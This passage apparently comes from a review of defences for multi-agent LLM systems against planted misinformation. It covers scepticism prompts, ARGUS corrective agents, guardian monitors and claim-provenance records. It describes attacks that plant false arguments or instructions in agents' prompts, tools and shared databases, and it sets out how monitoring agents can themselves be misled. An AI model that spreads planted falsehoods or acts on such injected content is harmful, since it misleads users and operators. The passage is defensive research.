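The simplest remedy is a one-sentence warning. Becker and colleagues told debating agents that the extra information they received might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question set, by up to 18 percentage points under voting and 28 under "consensus". When only one agent had read a false passage, the warning helped on WinoGrande and, for one model, on moral questions. In the other cases, the two agents that had not read the passage usually outvoted the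 third even without the warning.

They also tried the sentence with true passages and with no passage. The changes in accuracy ranged from −6 to +3 points, and none was statistically significant. Each set had only 98 to 148 questions, so the tests could have missed a real loss of a few points, but there is no sign of a large one.

Xu and colleagues wrote more elaborate instructions. In "cognitive anchoring", the agent settles on an answer from its own knowledge, compares the group's claims with it, and justifies any change. In "source scrutiny", it checks the conversation for signs of manipulation, such as an oddly perfect consensus. In tests of GPT-4o without roles, anchoring cut the share of right answers lost to the group from 46.0% to 17.8%, and scrutiny cut it to 26.5%. Their headline figure for all their defences, an average reduction of 74.4%, is relative to the original rate, so a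 fall from 46% to 12% would count as a 74% reduction.

The anchoring prompt tells the agent to base its conclusions solely on its own knowledge, which helps only if that knowledge is right. Xu and colleagues introduced their test with a correct group to evaluate the trained models, so the prompts' gains may come partly from agents resisting the group whether or not it is right.

Other prompts did much less. Tan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a cautious prompt that told it to accept correct information and resist incorrect information. The prompt made the model better at both on safety questions, but had practically no effect on knowledge questions, probably because the model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect information there.

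Some prompts that encourage reflection make models easier to persuade. Huang and colleagues asked models to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer, which tends to strengthen people's resistance to persuasion. The models became easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set, and GPT-4o-mini's robustness fell by an average of 19 points. But the two models that had been easiest to persuade mostly became more resistant.

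### Checking messages before they do harm

A separate agent can check claims for the group. Becker and colleagues added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the vote. In debates with one misinformed agent, the verifier changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on moral questions it lowered the accuracy of two models by 7 and 8 points. They blame the timing, because the agents had already stated their solutions when the list arrived. They didn't test an earlier verifier.

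ARGUS, a method by Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, intervenes while messages are still travelling. A corrective agent watches a limited number of channels between agents. At the start, it picks channels that carry many of the shortest routes through the network:

$$\text{score}(e) \propto \sum_{i \ne j} \frac{\sigma_{ij}(e)}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

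Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the number of shortest paths from agent $i$ to agent $j$, and $\sigma_{ij}(e)$ is the number of those paths that use channel $e$. The corrective agent compares each sentence of a message with its own model's knowledge and replaces false parts with persuasive corrections. It also guesses the goal of the false claims. In the next round, it favours busy, central channels whose messages resemble that goal.

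Li and colleagues tested this on 108 realistic tasks. They planted false arguments in one agent's prompt, in a tool or in a shared database. Without an attack, the system completed 87% of the tasks. Averaged over four models, attacks reduced this to 71%, and ARGUS raised it to 78%. A judge model also scored, from 0 to 10, how far the final output served the false claim's purpose. ARGUS lowered this score from 4.7 to 3.4, compared with 1.3 without an attack.

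Telling the corrective agent the truth in advance lowered the score only a little further, to 3.2. Removing the step that chooses new channels each round raised the score to 4.3. Finding the contaminated messages therefore seems to have mattered more than knowing what was wrong with them.

A competing method, G-Safeguard, cuts the links of suspicious agents. It lowered the judge's score to 3.9 but hardly changed how many tasks succeeded. An agent that holds one false belief may still be doing useful work, and the group loses that work when G-Safeguard cuts the agent off.

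The corrective agent in ARGUS can only recognise claims that contradict its model's knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that recent or changing information would need other defences. Their main results also come from systems under attack, so they don't show how often ARGUS would "correct" a true statement outside its model's knowledge.

The risk of rejecting true claims also applies to guardian agents, which monitor other agents and intervene. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 messages are false, and that a guardian flags 80% of the false messages and 5% of the true ones. It would flag 16 false messages and 49 true ones, so about three quarters of the flagged messages would be true. If the guardian deleted everything it flagged, the group would resist correction even if its individual members were open to it.

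Guardians reduced spread in the later version of the 2024 group-chat study, and *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports similar results for a guard designed to deal with "infected" agents as well as attackers. In groups of 20, the attack success rate after three rounds was 9.1% with the guard and 20.9% without it. In groups of 50, the rates were 9.2% and 17.3%. Some of these attacks planted instructions, so the figures are weaker evidence about false claims.

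A guardian is also an agent, so it can be misled. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) lists the parts of an agent-based fact-checker that an attacker can target, including its evidence, its memory and the messages it receives from other checkers. A guardian that searched for the invented Rowan wristband would have found the same articles as the other agents. If it ran on the same model as they did, it would probably share many of their mistakes. The most useful guardian would have a source of information that the group lacks.

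### Correcting a claim after it has spread

Yu and colleagues compared four defences in their network of invented claims. Two were in place from the start, and two began in round 6, after the fabricator had stopped.

| Defence | Starts | Agents accepting the claim at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4 |
| Reminder to think independently and judge the evidence | At the outset | 79.7 |
| "Official" label on the original web pages | At the outset | 83.4 |
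| Refutation articles on the web | Round 6 | 57.1 |
| Correction sent to every agent | Round 6 | 27.8 |

The later corrections worked far better, but this doesn't show that waiting is better. Both corrections named the false claim, while the reminder and the labels were general. A fair comparison of timing would require sending the same specific warning before the claim arrived. The labels also had little chance of working, since none of the official pages mentioned the invented item.

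The reminder's gain of five points is small compared with the 18 points that Becker and colleagues gained with one sentence. Their agents could often work out the right answer once they distrusted the passage, but an agent that distrusts an article about an unknown wristband has no knowledge of its own to use instead.

Sending a correction to every agent reduced acceptance of the false claim the most, but more than a quarter of the agents still accepted it. The false articles stayed on the web, and the agents kept their earlier notes. A correction also requires someone who knows the claim is false and can reach every agent. This is realistic for the operator of a closed system but much less so on the open web.

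Few of these experiments checked what a remedy does to true information.

| Remedy | When it acts | Cost | Tested on true information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues; Tan and colleagues) | Before the agent joins a group | Access to the weights; questions with known answers | Yes, with corrections of wrong answers |
| Resistance training (Huang and colleagues) | Before the agent joins a group | Access to the weights; 400 examples per model | Not with corrections |
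| Mixed training (Xu and colleagues) | Before the agent joins a group | Access to the weights; two sets of examples | Partly, with agents that were already right |
| Scepticism sentence (Becker and colleagues) | While the agent reads | One sentence | Yes, with no significant loss |
| Verifier (Becker and colleagues) | Just before the vote | One extra reply per debate | Main results cover false passages |
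| ARGUS (Li and colleagues) | While messages travel | Extra model calls in every round | Main results cover attacks |
| Refutations and corrections (Yu and colleagues) | After the claim has spread | Somebody who knows the truth; control of the platform for the correction | No, all 540 claims were false |

Without such a test, researchers cannot tell whether a remedy improves agents' judgment or only replaces one source of influence with another. The agents that dropped a false claim after a correction may have weighed the correction carefully, or they may have just believed the latest official message. In that case, a mistaken correction could lead them to drop a true claim just as easily.

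### Records of where a claim came from

Agents could judge claims better if each came with its history. In the Rowan trial, that history would have shown that all three articles originated with one fabricator.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether a record of a claim's source and evidence survives being passed between models. They took claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts and sent each through a chain of five small models. Each model had to write a short "verified" summary for the next, although it could not verify anything. In one version the models passed on only text, and in the other they also passed on the claim's source, evidence, history and a label stating whether it was supported.

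After passing through five different models as text alone, only 31% of the claims kept their original meaning, and 59% of the statements in the final summaries had no support in the original claim or the evidence. With the record, 96% kept their meaning and the unsupported share fell to 3%. When one model filled all five places, 63% kept their meaning with text alone and 97% with the record.

Some of this gain may come from the format. In the version with the record, each model had to return the claim in a separate labelled field, which encourages copying. Cao and Dou write that future work should test the parts of the record separately. Most models copied the record faithfully, but Mistral, fourth in the mixed chain, kept it complete in only 65% of cases.

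The record also preserves the claim itself, true or false, without checking it or stopping it. Its benefit depends on whether the next agent takes a label such as "unsupported" seriously, and the experiment did not measure belief. In Metales and colleagues' test with reprinted news reports, some models ignored a note that the reports had a common origin, and another overreacted to it.

Records can mislead in other ways. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, distinguishes between claims that have a citation, claims whose citation is relevant, and claims whose citation supports them. A false claim about Lofton could carry a genuine link to a page about his baseball career. The survey also treats tracing a claim through summaries, memories and rewritten messages as an unsolved problem. If an agent restates a claim without its record, the claim looks new, so an attacker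 would have good reason to leave the record out.

A record of where claims came from would be most reliable if the software that carries the messages kept it, because it would not depend on the agents to copy anything. The log could show that five agreeing agents had all read the same article, though not whether their claim is true.
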